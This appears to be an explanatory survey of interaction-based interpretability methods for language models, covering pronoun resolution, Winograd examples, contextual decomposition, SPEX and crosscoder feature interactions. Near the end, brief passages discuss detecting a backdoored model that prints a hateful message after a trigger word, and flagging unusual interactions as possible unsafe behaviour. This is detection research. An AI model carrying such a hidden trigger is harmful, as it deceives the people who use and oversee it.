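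An antecedent and a pronoun can interact only if the pronoun is a feature and the output is a decision made after it. "Anna called Paul because she was late" met both conditions when the output was whether the first-named person was late, and the effect of "she" depended on whose name came first.

Pronoun prediction tests show which earlier words make "she" more likely, but a model could predict the pronoun by counting male and female nouns. Tests of a decision the model makes after the pronoun show whether it connects the pronoun to one particular person.

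### The trophy and the suitcase

In "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too small", gender does not show whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase. Sentences like this come from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a 2012 test that requires common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. In this example, the output is the log-odds of "suitcase" over "trophy" as the referent of "it", and the only features are "not" and "small". The numbers are invented.

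| Words kept | v |
|---|---|
| neither | 0 |
| "not" | 0.2 |
| "small" | −1 |
| "not" and "small" | 2 |

The interaction between "not" and "small" is 2 − 0.2 + 1 + 0 = +2.8. Without "not", "small" points to the trophy, because a small trophy fits easily. Adding "not" changes the effect of "small" from −1 to +1.8, so that it points to the suitcase. Resolving the pronoun therefore depends on the negation. The Shapley values are 1.6 for "not" and 0.4 for "small", so a heat map of these values would suggest that "small" hardly matters.

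The score of +2.8 is for the interaction between "not" and "small", and it shows which clues the model combines to choose a referent. The score does not link "it" to "suitcase", since neither word is in the pair.

Winograd sentences come in pairs that differ in one word or phrase, here "small" and "big". A model can answer both versions correctly with additive effects alone, without an interaction between "not" and the size word, if it always links "small" to the suitcase and "big" to the trophy. It fails only when "not" is removed, as in "The trophy fits in the suitcase because it is small", where "it" is the trophy. Testing for the interaction therefore requires both size words with and without "not", just as the negation test required "good", "bad", "not good" and "not bad".

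Masking causes another problem here. In "The trophy does ___ fit in the suitcase because it is too small", the word "too" shows that the gap should contain "not". If the model fills in "not", v(small) might be 1.5 instead of −1, which would reduce the interaction to 0.3 even though the model interprets the sentence correctly. Using four natural sentences instead of masking words avoids this problem.

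### Splitting an LSTM's prediction into parts

The main early study of pronouns, *Analysing Neural Language Models* (Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes, 2019), examined an LSTM with two layers of 650 units, trained to predict words in Wikipedia text. Jumelet and colleagues extended contextual decomposition, the method that Murdoch and colleagues had used on negation.

The method splits every internal state of the network into a part that comes from a chosen phrase and a part that comes from elsewhere. The final score for a word such as "he" is the sum of the phrase's contribution, the contribution of everything else, and a fixed number for that word. Jumelet and colleagues call such fixed numbers *intercepts*, which are learned weights that don't depend on the input. The network's gates also have intercepts.

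The split has to get past two obstacles at each step.

The first is that the network applies nonlinear functions to sums of signals from the phrase, the other words and the intercept. As in the negation study, the method splits each result among these signals by averaging over the orders in which they can be added.

The second is that the network multiplies signals. A gate is a multiplier between 0 and 1 that controls how much of a signal passes. The forget gate has three parts (phrase, other words, intercept) and multiplies a stored state that has two parts, which gives six products. The input gate and the new information have three parts each, so multiplying them gives nine more. Someone has to decide which of these 15 products to attribute to the phrase.

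Murdoch and colleagues assigned the phrase five products, none of which involves other words. *Generalised contextual decomposition* lets the analyst choose which products to assign. For their main results, Jumelet and colleagues added two products in which the phrase supplies the information and other words supply the gate, because the subject of a sentence determines the form of the verb, while the words in between determine when the network should use that information. An eighth product, between two intercepts, counts toward the phrase only while the network is reading it. They also ran a version that tracks only the intercepts, to see what the model would predict by default.

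### "He" by default

Jumelet and colleagues built their sentences from the templates of WinoBias, a 2018 collection for studying gender bias in coreference. Each sentence has a subject and an object and stops just before a pronoun. One set uses clearly gendered nouns such as "king" and "bride", and the other uses job titles that are only stereotypically male or female, such as "doctor" and "nurse". Each set has 500 sentences for each combination of subject and object gender, for a total of 4,000.

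The table shows how often "he" scored higher than "she". The subject and object columns each use only that noun phrase's contribution and leave out the final intercepts for "he" and "she".

| Subject, object | Gendered nouns: whole model | Subject | Object | Job titles: whole model | Subject | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| male, male | 100% | 93.2% | 97.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| male, female | 58.6% | 86.4% | 0.8% | 94.6% | 99.6% | 84.0% |
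| female, male | 37.0% | 0.6% | 97.2% | 88.8% | 77.4% | 100% |
| female, female | 1.2% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 84.6% | 75.6% | 84.0% |

Clearly gendered nouns almost always shift the prediction toward the pronoun that matches their gender. When the subject and object differ in gender, the model slightly prefers the pronoun that matches the subject, even though the object is closer. This is a small exception to the general pattern that more distant words have less influence.

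The model favours "he" by default. Its final intercept is 7.75 for "he" and 6.09 for "she", a difference of 1.66 in log-odds, which makes "he" about five times as likely before any word has an effect. "He" was nearly four times as frequent as "she" in the training text, so this difference could simply reflect frequency. But with the final intercepts left out, the gate intercepts alone still favoured "he" in 92% to 98% of sentences with gendered nouns.

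Frequency does not explain every default the study found. For verbs, the same LSTM defaulted to the singular, although the plural forms in the test occurred more than five times as often in its training text. Jumelet and colleagues found similar results with a second LSTM, and say that a wider range of models is needed to explain where defaults come from.

With job titles, the model mostly predicts the default, "he". It did so in 84.6% of sentences with two stereotypically female jobs. It associates "doctor" with "he", but "nurse" is usually not enough to make it predict "she". Even without the final intercepts, the contribution of a stereotypically female subject favoured "he" in about three quarters of the sentences. That contribution includes the noun's products with the gate intercepts, so it may include some of the default.

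### Is this coreference?

Jumelet and colleagues found that female nouns make "she" more likely. A model could do this without connecting the pronoun to anyone, so the finding doesn't justify their conclusion that the model resolves anaphora successfully in their experiment.

Additive contributions alone can also explain much of the pattern. Suppose the default adds 1.66 in favour of "he" and each female noun subtracts 1.2. The total is +0.46 with one female noun, so the model predicts "he", and −0.74 with two, so it predicts "she". The published results are similar. In sentences with two women, the subject's contribution plus the final intercepts favoured "he" 77.2% of the time, and the object's contribution plus the intercepts favoured it 88.8% of the time, but the whole model chose "he" in only 1.2% of sentences.

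The contributions of female nouns do suggest an interaction, although the paper does not discuss this. If contributions simply added up, a female subject would contribute the same amount whatever the object was. But with the final intercepts included, a female subject's contribution favoured "he" 77.2% of the time when the object was also female and 29.2% when the object was male. Female objects show the same pattern, with 88.8% next to a female subject and 47.2% next to a male one. A female noun thus seems to get less credit for "she" when another female noun is present, as the redundant words "bad" and "awful" did. This would be an interaction between two possible antecedents, not between an antecedent and its pronoun. It could also come from how the method divides credit inside the activation functions, where two signals that change the output in the same direction share the effect.

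The exact numbers depend on which orders are averaged over. Murdoch and colleagues used only orders that add the intercept first, which gives it a larger share. Jumelet and colleagues noticed this effect only after peer review and switched to all orders. With the intercept first, the 77.2% for female subjects becomes 50.0% and the 29.2% becomes 6.2%, but the direction of the difference is the same.

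The paper also plots each noun's share of the total score for "he" minus its share of the total score for "she". This measure is less reliable than the percentages because adding the same constant to every word's score changes the shares but not the model's probabilities. If a noun contributes 2 to a total of 10 for "he" and 1.8 to a total of 9 for "she", both shares are 20%. The plot would then show no preference, even though the noun raises the log-odds of "he" by 0.2.

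### How the method differs from a Shapley index

Generalised contextual decomposition uses Shapley values, but it is not a Shapley interaction index.

- **Players:** SII and its relatives treat words as the players. Contextual decomposition applies the Shapley average to signals inside individual activation functions.
- **Missing words:** The network always processes the full sentence, so there is no mask or baseline to choose. The analyst instead has to choose which products count as part of a phrase.
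- **Result:** The method returns one contribution per phrase and assigns each interaction to one side or the other. A Shapley index returns a separate score for the pair.
- **Access:** The method needs the network's weights and a set of equations for its architecture, while a Shapley index needs only outputs.

Generalised contextual decomposition handles defaults better than Shapley-type scores do. All the Shapley-type scores explain how the output differs from v(none), so they don't show a preference for "he" that exists before any word is present. An analyst who used SII on these sentences would see "woman" pushing towards "she" but could miss the male default. Publishing v(none) with the scores solves this, at least when the baseline is neutral.

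Contextual decomposition now has a version for transformers. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026) describes how researchers used it to find the attention heads responsible for the cancer grades a BERT model gave to pathology reports. Researchers could try the same approach on pronouns.

### Linking sentences in HotpotQA

The closest thing to coreference evidence from a more recent language model comes from *SPEX*, which tested Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 100 multi-article questions from HotpotQA. Human annotators had marked the sentences needed to answer each question. *SPEX* used sentences as features and checked whether the strongest interactions contained the marked sentences.

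The measure takes the ten strongest interactions, calculates what fraction of the sentences in each one is marked, and averages the ten fractions:

$$\text{Recovery@10} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{|S^* \cap S_i|}{|S_i|}$$

S* is the set of marked sentences, and S_i is the set of sentences in the i-th strongest interaction. A group of three sentences, two of them marked, scores 2/3. At every number of model calls tested, SPEX scored higher than Faith-Shap and the related Faith-Banzhaf index, both limited to groups of up to three. SPEX came close to its best result with relatively few calls.

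The formula rewards finding relevant sentences more than finding joint effects. A single marked sentence, if it counts as an interaction, gets a full score of 1, and so does a pair of marked sentences that leaves out a third. A perfect average is impossible because, according to *SPEX*, no answer needs more than three sentences, and three sentences form only seven different groups, including single sentences and pairs. At least three of the ten interactions must therefore include an unmarked sentence, which limits the average to 0.9 when interactions can contain up to three sentences.

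In the paper's most striking example, a text of 128 sentences, the strongest three-sentence interaction is among the three marked sentences. There are 341,376 possible groups of three, so this is very unlikely to be luck. But it is one example, and the ranking compares that group only with other groups of three.

Such a result is indirect evidence about coreference. Suppose the question is "Where was the film's director born?" and two articles contain the sentences "The film's director was Ann Lee" and "Lee was born in Ohio." A model that connects the two mentions of Lee should need both sentences, so their interaction should be positive. But a comparison question such as "Which of these two films came out first?" also requires two sentences, and neither has to refer to anything in the other. A model might also answer "Ohio" because it is the only birthplace in the text. The second sentence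 would then be enough, and the interaction would be small even though a careful reader would need both.

The score also can't show that the shared name caused the interaction. A simple check is to change "Lee" to "Park" in the second sentence, which should make the interaction disappear if the name was responsible.

### Flat annotations and structured explanations

Sanchez and Yu raise a different objection to the HotpotQA test. Yu is also one of the authors of *SPEX*, so the criticism comes partly from inside the project. The annotations are a flat set, while SPEX returns interactions, which also describe how the members of a group work together. (Sanchez and Yu call the annotations a set of words, but the *SPEX* test used marked sentences.)

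Suppose the annotators marked sentences A and B. These invented values show how much each raises the log-probability of the answer.

| How the model uses them | A alone | B alone | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It needs both | 0 | 0 | 3 | +3 |
| Each adds some evidence | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Either one is enough | 3 | 3 | 3 | −3 |

The annotation is the same in all three rows, so it can't be used to check whether an interaction has the right sign or should exist at all. An interaction of −3 would count as a success because it is strong, even though it means that the model did not have to combine the sentences.

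Sanchez and Yu grade explanation methods on five levels of evidence. They rate SPEX as partly meeting three, including validation against independent experts or references, and as not addressing another, whether different users would understand an explanation the same way. They note that no expert reviewed the interactions directly. A better reference for HotpotQA would have annotators label each sentence as necessary or replaceable, which would predict the sign of an interaction.

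### Other pairwise evidence on pronouns

Researchers have scored pairs of names and pronouns in transformers, but mostly with attention weights. *Mind the GAP* (2018) introduced a collection of ambiguous pronouns and tried the simple rule of choosing the name that attends most to the pronoun. The attention heads that specialised in coreference differed from one model to the next. Combining all 48 heads worked better than using the best one, which suggests that no single head contains the whole relation. Attention weights don't measure interaction, so these scores can't show that a name changes the pronoun's effect on any output.

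*Picking BERT's Brain* (2020) instead compared BERT's internal representations of pronouns with two simple reference models built from fixed word vectors. One model joined the pronoun's vector to its antecedent's, and the other joined it to that of a different noun in the sentence. BERT's representations were consistently more similar to the first model's.

That study's control for position is worth copying. In "Maria said that Eva had blamed herself", the reflexive pronoun refers to Eva, the closer name. If "her" replaces "herself", the pronoun can't refer to Eva and most naturally refers to Maria. The antecedent is the nearer noun in one sentence and the earlier noun in the other, so a preference for either position can't produce the result. But the study did not measure an effect on the output, and a representation may contain information that the model never uses.

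A literature search found no study that computes Shapley-type interactions for coreference across a corpus. The closest work, by Singhvi and colleagues, covers syntax, idioms and speech.

### How well do current models resolve coreference?

The gap isn't due to a lack of capable models. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026), 73 people and more than 40 language model configurations judged whether "they" in 174 Reddit comments was plural, generic or a reference to one specific person. The best model, Kimi K3, was right 94.5% of the time, compared with 86.2% for the majority vote of the human annotators. Only the best individual did better than the model, at 95.7%. The people and models only had to judge the number of people, not identify the antecedent, and Hartmann left out truly ambiguous comments.

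Winograd-type sentences have also become less useful for testing models' ability. *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset* (2025) notes that WinoGrande, a set of about 44,000 such problems, was easier for large language models than its designers expected.

Finding every group of coreferring expressions in a document is harder. Straka (2026), in *CorPipe at CRAC 2026*, reports the results of an annual competition on 27 datasets in 19 languages. Straka's specialised system won with an average score of 77.1. The best entry based on a generative language model averaged 74.3 but did better than Straka's system on seven of the datasets.

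Language models still handle ambiguity poorly, and this affects interaction scores. Hartmann describes a 2025 experiment by Shore and colleagues in which language models could recognise ambiguous sentences when asked to, but picked a referent anyway when asked to resolve the pronoun. Masking "not" or "small" in the trophy sentence can create this kind of ambiguity. If a model then picks the trophy with a log-odds of −3 instead of staying near 0, that arbitrary choice shifts the second difference by about 3.

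### An experiment that would fill the gap

A direct test should make the pronoun a feature and ask a question that the model can't answer from the names or the pronoun alone. One possible item is "Maria is the pilot and Tom is the cook. She was late." The output is the log-odds of "yes" over "no" for the question "Was the pilot late?" Swapping the names and changing the pronoun independently gives four versions.

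| | "She was late" | "He was late" |
|---|---|---|
| Maria is the pilot, Tom is the cook | yes | no |
| Tom is the pilot, Maria is the cook | no | yes |

If the log-odds favour the correct answer by 3 in each of the four versions, the second difference is 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 12. The second difference is zero for any model that only adds the effect of the names to the effect of the pronoun. All four versions are ordinary English with no masks, and swapping the names also swaps which antecedent is closer.

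Some items should use two women and alternate "herself" with "her", to test grammar instead of gender. Others should be deliberately ambiguous, such as "Maria is the pilot and Eva is the cook. She was late." A model that answers these confidently is guessing, and its interaction scores on masked text are less trustworthy.

The analyst would turn the four-way comparison into a Shapley index by repeating it with different subsets of the surrounding words present. This is useful in longer passages, where it would show whether the link between name and pronoun holds when other clues are missing.

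A second experiment could use natural text with annotated coreference. Specialised systems like Straka's already score the possible antecedents of each pronoun, so the log-odds of the correct antecedent over the nearest wrong one can serve as the value function. Interactions between the other words would then show which clues the system combines, as the interaction between "not" and "small" did in the trophy example. The analyst would have to keep the list of possible antecedents fixed, because masking a word could otherwise remove one from it.

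A model that answers all four versions of the pilot item correctly must have a positive interaction, so the score is more informative when some answers are wrong. Suppose a model assumes that pilots are men and answers "yes" whenever the pronoun is "he". It gets two of the four versions right, but its interaction is zero because the stereotype is a main effect of the pronoun. A model that connects the names to the pronouns but is biased towards male pilots could also get one or two answers wrong, but its interaction would still be clearly positive.

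## What can an accurate pairwise score still fail to show?

A pairwise score computed exactly, using a baseline that the model handles sensibly, correctly describes how the output responds to the two words. But the score depends on the scale of the output and on the units the analyst chose, and it doesn't directly show how the model computed the output.

### The output scale can create an interaction

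Take again the model in which each of two words adds 2 to the log-odds and nothing else has any effect.

| Words kept | Log-odds | Probability | Log of the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.500 | −0.693 |
| first | 2 | 0.881 | −0.127 |
| second | 2 | 0.881 | −0.127 |
| both | 4 | 0.982 | −0.018 |
| **Interaction** | **0** | **−0.28** | **−0.46** |

The −0.28 arises only because a probability cannot exceed 100%. The last column matters for generated text, where *SPEX* uses log-probabilities as the value function.

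Log-odds aren't a neutral scale either. If a model's output probability is 50% with neither word, 70% with either word alone and 90% with both, the words' effects add up exactly in probability, but their interaction in log-odds is about +0.50.

When one word reverses the direction of another's effect, the sign of their interaction is the same on every output scale that keeps larger outputs larger. In the "not bad" example, "bad" lowers the output on its own and raises it after "not". The interaction is the second effect minus the first, a positive number minus a negative one, so it is positive on all of these scales. It is +4 in log-odds and +0.82 in probabilities. If neither word's effect changes direction, there is always such a scale on which the interaction is zero. This reasoning applies to one context at a time, so the sign of an averaged score is only guaranteed to stay the same across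 these scales if the reversal occurs in every context.

Log-odds are usually better than probabilities for studying how a model combines words, because a classifier's last step turns a sum of evidence into a probability and squeezes large values together. Sarpong and Commey use a class's *logit*, its raw score before that step, as the output. With several classes, a single logit can mislead. If a pair of words raises the logits of all classes by 1, each logit has an interaction of +1, but no probability changes. Using the difference between two classes' logits avoids this problem.

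Probabilities are a better scale than log-odds when the question is about consequences. If each wrongly deleted review costs a website the same amount, and the classifier's probabilities are accurate, the expected cost is proportional to the probability. Going from 50% to 88% then raises the expected cost far more than going from 98.2% to 99.8%, although both are steps of about 2 in log-odds. An averaged score can't be converted from one scale to the other, which is another reason to publish the model outputs used to compute it.

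### Four words in a trolley puzzle

An accurate pairwise score may still miss an interaction among more than two words. *SPEX* includes an altered trolley puzzle in which the trolley is heading away from the people, and GPT-4o mini usually answers it wrongly. SHAP gives its most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley", while SPEX finds a single negative interaction that joins both occurrences with "pulling" and "lever".

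Accurate pair scores can fail to show whether an effect comes from separate pairs or from a larger group of words. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model has an effect of −3 that appears only when all four words are present. SII gives each of the six pairs a third of it, or −1. A second model has a separate effect of −1 for each pair and no effects that require three or four words. Its SII pair scores are identical, but when only two of the words are present, it has an effect of −1 and the first model has none.

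| Number of the four words kept | One four-word effect | Six pair effects |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | −3 |
| 4 | −3 | −6 |

Masking one word removes the whole effect in the first model and half of it in the second. Someone diagnosing a model's errors would want to know which of these is happening.

The four-word interaction is consistent with GPT-4o mini having memorised the original puzzle, since the words together identify that puzzle much better than any one of them does. But *SPEX* only suggests memorisation, and it gives users a general warning against over-interpreting its results.

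That caution is justified. A model that had never seen the puzzle would also need "trolley", "pulling" and "lever" to understand the situation, and it could still misjudge it after reading all of them. Masking words in one prompt therefore can't establish that the model memorised the puzzle during training. The interaction also leaves out the "not" in "You should not pull the lever", but that isn't evidence of memorisation either. The experiment masked only the story and kept the final question fixed, so that "not" could never have appeared in an interaction.

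Changing the prompt would be more informative. The four versions described earlier would show whether the model uses the trolley's direction. A second test could retell the story with a cart and a switch. If the errors disappear, the familiar wording probably caused them. If they persist, the test is inconclusive, because a model may recognise a famous plot in new words. The published result covers one prompt and a July 2024 version of GPT-4o mini, so it doesn't show how current models answer.

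### One interaction, several mechanisms

Scores based on removing words use only the model's outputs, so two models with the same outputs get the same scores, however differently they work inside. Sarpong and Commey list this property, *implementation invariance*, among the axioms of attribution. It is sensible for describing behaviour, but it means that a pairwise interaction score can't identify the mechanism inside the model.

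For example, one classifier could add −0.5 for "not", −2 for "bad" and +4 for the stored phrase "not bad". Another could use the same scores for the single words but reverse any sentiment word that follows a negation, turning the −2 into +2. Both give the full phrase +1.5 and agree when one or both words are missing, so the interaction is +4 in both cases.

Testing "not dreadful" would distinguish a classifier that reverses the sentiment of negated words from one that has only stored a different negated phrase. But a classifier with a separate entry for every negated word could match the reversing one on every input, and then no experiment on the input words would distinguish the two.

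According to Butler and colleagues, finding out which inputs matter together is a precursor to finding out how a model computes with them. To study that computation, researchers have applied the same ideas to parts of the network.

### Interactions between attention heads

In one experiment, Butler and colleagues used the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the features and removed a head by setting its output to zero. The value function was the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about US history. They studied three layers at a time, near the start, middle and end of the network.

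Deleting heads based on these results produced models that did better on test questions than models pruned with LASSO, which scores heads individually, or with the best of 5,000 random selections. So the interactions contained useful information about the network. They also accounted for more of the variation in accuracy in the deeper layers, especially interactions between heads in the same layer.

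Using accuracy as the value function can make two heads appear to interact when their effects simply add. Suppose the right answer trails by 1.5 points when both heads are missing, and each head adds 1 point to it. The answer is still wrong with either head alone but right with both, so the interaction in accuracy on that question is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1. Averaging over many questions smooths out these jumps but doesn't guarantee that they cancel, so some of the reported interaction may come from the value function.

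### A proposal for measuring unusual interactions

MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris propose a general definition of interaction in the forum post *Attributing to interactions with GCPD and GWPD*. They remove an input or component by replacing its value with the one it takes on other examples. The interaction between two of them is what remains of the output after subtracting the average output and each one's effect averaged over the other.

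If the model multiplies two values x and y, the interaction for current values x₀ and y₀ works out as

$$(x_0-\mu_x)(y_0-\mu_y)-\mathrm{Cov}(x,y)$$

Here μ is an average and the covariance measures how much x and y usually rise and fall together. If x and y both average 2, have a covariance of 1 and currently equal 5 and 4, the score is (5 − 2) × (4 − 2) − 1 = 5. A second difference with independently drawn replacements would be 6. Subtracting the covariance makes the score average zero over the data, so it picks out cases where two components interact more or less than usual. The post defines a separate measure for their typical interaction.

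This suits one use that MacLeod and colleagues suggest, which is to compare a model's interactions on new data with those on data that people have checked thoroughly, because a new interaction might be a sign of unsafe behaviour. Their post explains the mathematics but does not test this use.

Redundancy is a good reason to measure interactions between components. Some transformers have "name mover" heads, which copy a name into the answer, and backup heads that seem to take over only when the main ones fail. Suppose the main head contributes 3 to the answer's score and the backup would contribute 2.5 in its absence. Deleting the main head lowers the score by only 0.5 and deleting the backup changes nothing, so neither seems important. Deleting both lowers the score by 3. The interaction is 3 − 3 − 2.5 + 0 = −2.5, and this negative value reveals the redundancy.

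Even this score doesn't identify the mechanism. Two heads that are always active would give the same four outputs as a main head and its backup if a later layer limited their combined effect. Distinguishing the cases would require recording the backup head's own output and checking whether it changes when the main head is removed.

### Interactions between learned features

A single head or neuron may take part in many unrelated computations, so researchers also look for more meaningful units. The numbers a model computes on the way to its output are called activations. A *crosscoder* is an auxiliary network that learns to reconstruct the activations in several layers at once from one shared list of learned features. Only a few of these features are active for any token. They are patterns inside the model, unlike the words and sentences that an analyst can mask.

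*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) introduces a measure of interaction for them. For each neuron and token, the method finds the learned feature i that pushes the neuron hardest. Every other active feature j gets a score for its interaction with i at neuron k:

$$I_k(i,j)=\frac{\lVert w_k\rVert}{N}\,\lvert u_j\,r_{jk}\rvert$$

Here u_j is the activity of feature j, r_jk is the strength of its connection to neuron k, w_k holds the neuron's outgoing weights, and N is a normalising constant. The score bounds the error that feature j can cause when we predict the neuron from feature i alone.

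This measure uses a looser notion of interaction than a second difference. Suppose a neuron outputs max(0, z), and two learned features raise z by 3 and 2. The neuron outputs 5 with both features, 3 or 2 with only one, and 0 with neither, so the second difference is zero. The new measure still counts the smaller increase, 2, as an interaction. It detects features that influence the same neuron, whether or not one changes the other's effect. However, the paper reports that deleting features according to this measure gave qualitatively similar results to deleting them according to STII, which takes far longer to compute.

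The main experiments used TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small model that writes simple stories, and a crosscoder with 1,536 learned features. The researchers averaged the scores over 10,000 tokens and grouped the features into 73 clusters. GPT-4o had already written a description of each feature. To test whether the clusters were meaningful, the researchers showed it up to five descriptions from one cluster and asked it to pick another member from five candidates. It was right 66% of the time on average, compared with 20% for guessing.

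Features that influence the same neurons tend to have related descriptions, but this doesn't show that they compute anything together. They could end up in one cluster just because they are active on the same kinds of words. Clustering features by how often they are active together would be a useful comparison.

The units are also partly a choice. When the researchers penalised interactions during the crosscoder's training, the strongest feature's average share of the total push on a neuron rose from 30% to 60%, and the crosscoder reconstructed the activations almost as accurately. The language model hadn't changed, so much of the interaction depended on how the crosscoder divided up the activations. Similarly, merging "never" and "fails" into one unit left no interaction with "impress".

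One preliminary result supports using interactions to detect unusual behaviour. In a model trained to print a hateful message after a trigger word, the trigger and some of the message's tokens had much stronger interactions than typical tokens, although the crosscoder had never seen the trigger in training.

The measure has an explicit form only for a transformer's MLP layers, which process each token separately. Attention layers carry information from "not" to "bad" or from a name to a pronoun, so the method can't yet trace negation or coreference through a network.

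### Can people read and use these explanations?

An interaction explanation is longer than a heat map and harder to read. Even a ten-word sentence has 45 pairs, before counting larger groups. In *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations*, Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken (2024) object for this reason to a method that scores every group. They divide the features into groups whose members interact and give each group one score. Ten words can be divided in 115,975 ways, so they use a statistical test to rule out poor divisions. The resulting explanation is short, but it omits any interaction between the groups.

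Developers of these methods acknowledge the problem. *SPEX* notes that reading interactions by hand can be slow, and Butler and colleagues say interactions are harder to interpret than single-feature scores. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021) called for better visualisations and more advanced user studies.

*EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to end users, includes some direct evidence, though not about text. Participants saw a two-dimensional heat map of two interacting features, such as age and body weight in a diabetes prediction, and only a few could interpret it correctly. Participants wanted to choose the pairs of features themselves, and one expected the display to show "some correlation between them", which is different from an interaction.

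Chen and colleagues asked nine crowdworkers to guess a model's predictions for 100 film reviews from the top words or phrases chosen by HEDGE and other methods. This tests whether a phrase suggests the label the model predicted. Someone can guess "negative" from "waste of good" without understanding how the model combines the words, so the task provides little evidence about pair scores. Tsang and colleagues compared Archipelago's results with annotators' labels, which is even further from observing how a reader uses an explanation.

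In a more demanding example from biology, Sanchez and Yu describe a study that used a version of iterative random forests, a method Yu helped develop, to look for genes that interact in a heart disease. Biologists reviewed the candidates without knowing which were highly ranked, mid-ranked or random controls. Laboratory experiments later confirmed four of the five suggested genes and gene interactions. Experts can evidently use interactions when each one refers to something they know how to test.

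A comparable study on text could ask people to predict a model's output when a word is removed. For "not bad", the heat map shows +1.5 for "not" and 0 for "bad", so a reader would expect an output of 0 without "not", but the correct answer is −2. A reader who sees −0.5 for "not", −2 for "bad" and +4 for the pair can work this out by dropping both scores that involve "not", but only if they know to read the numbers this way.
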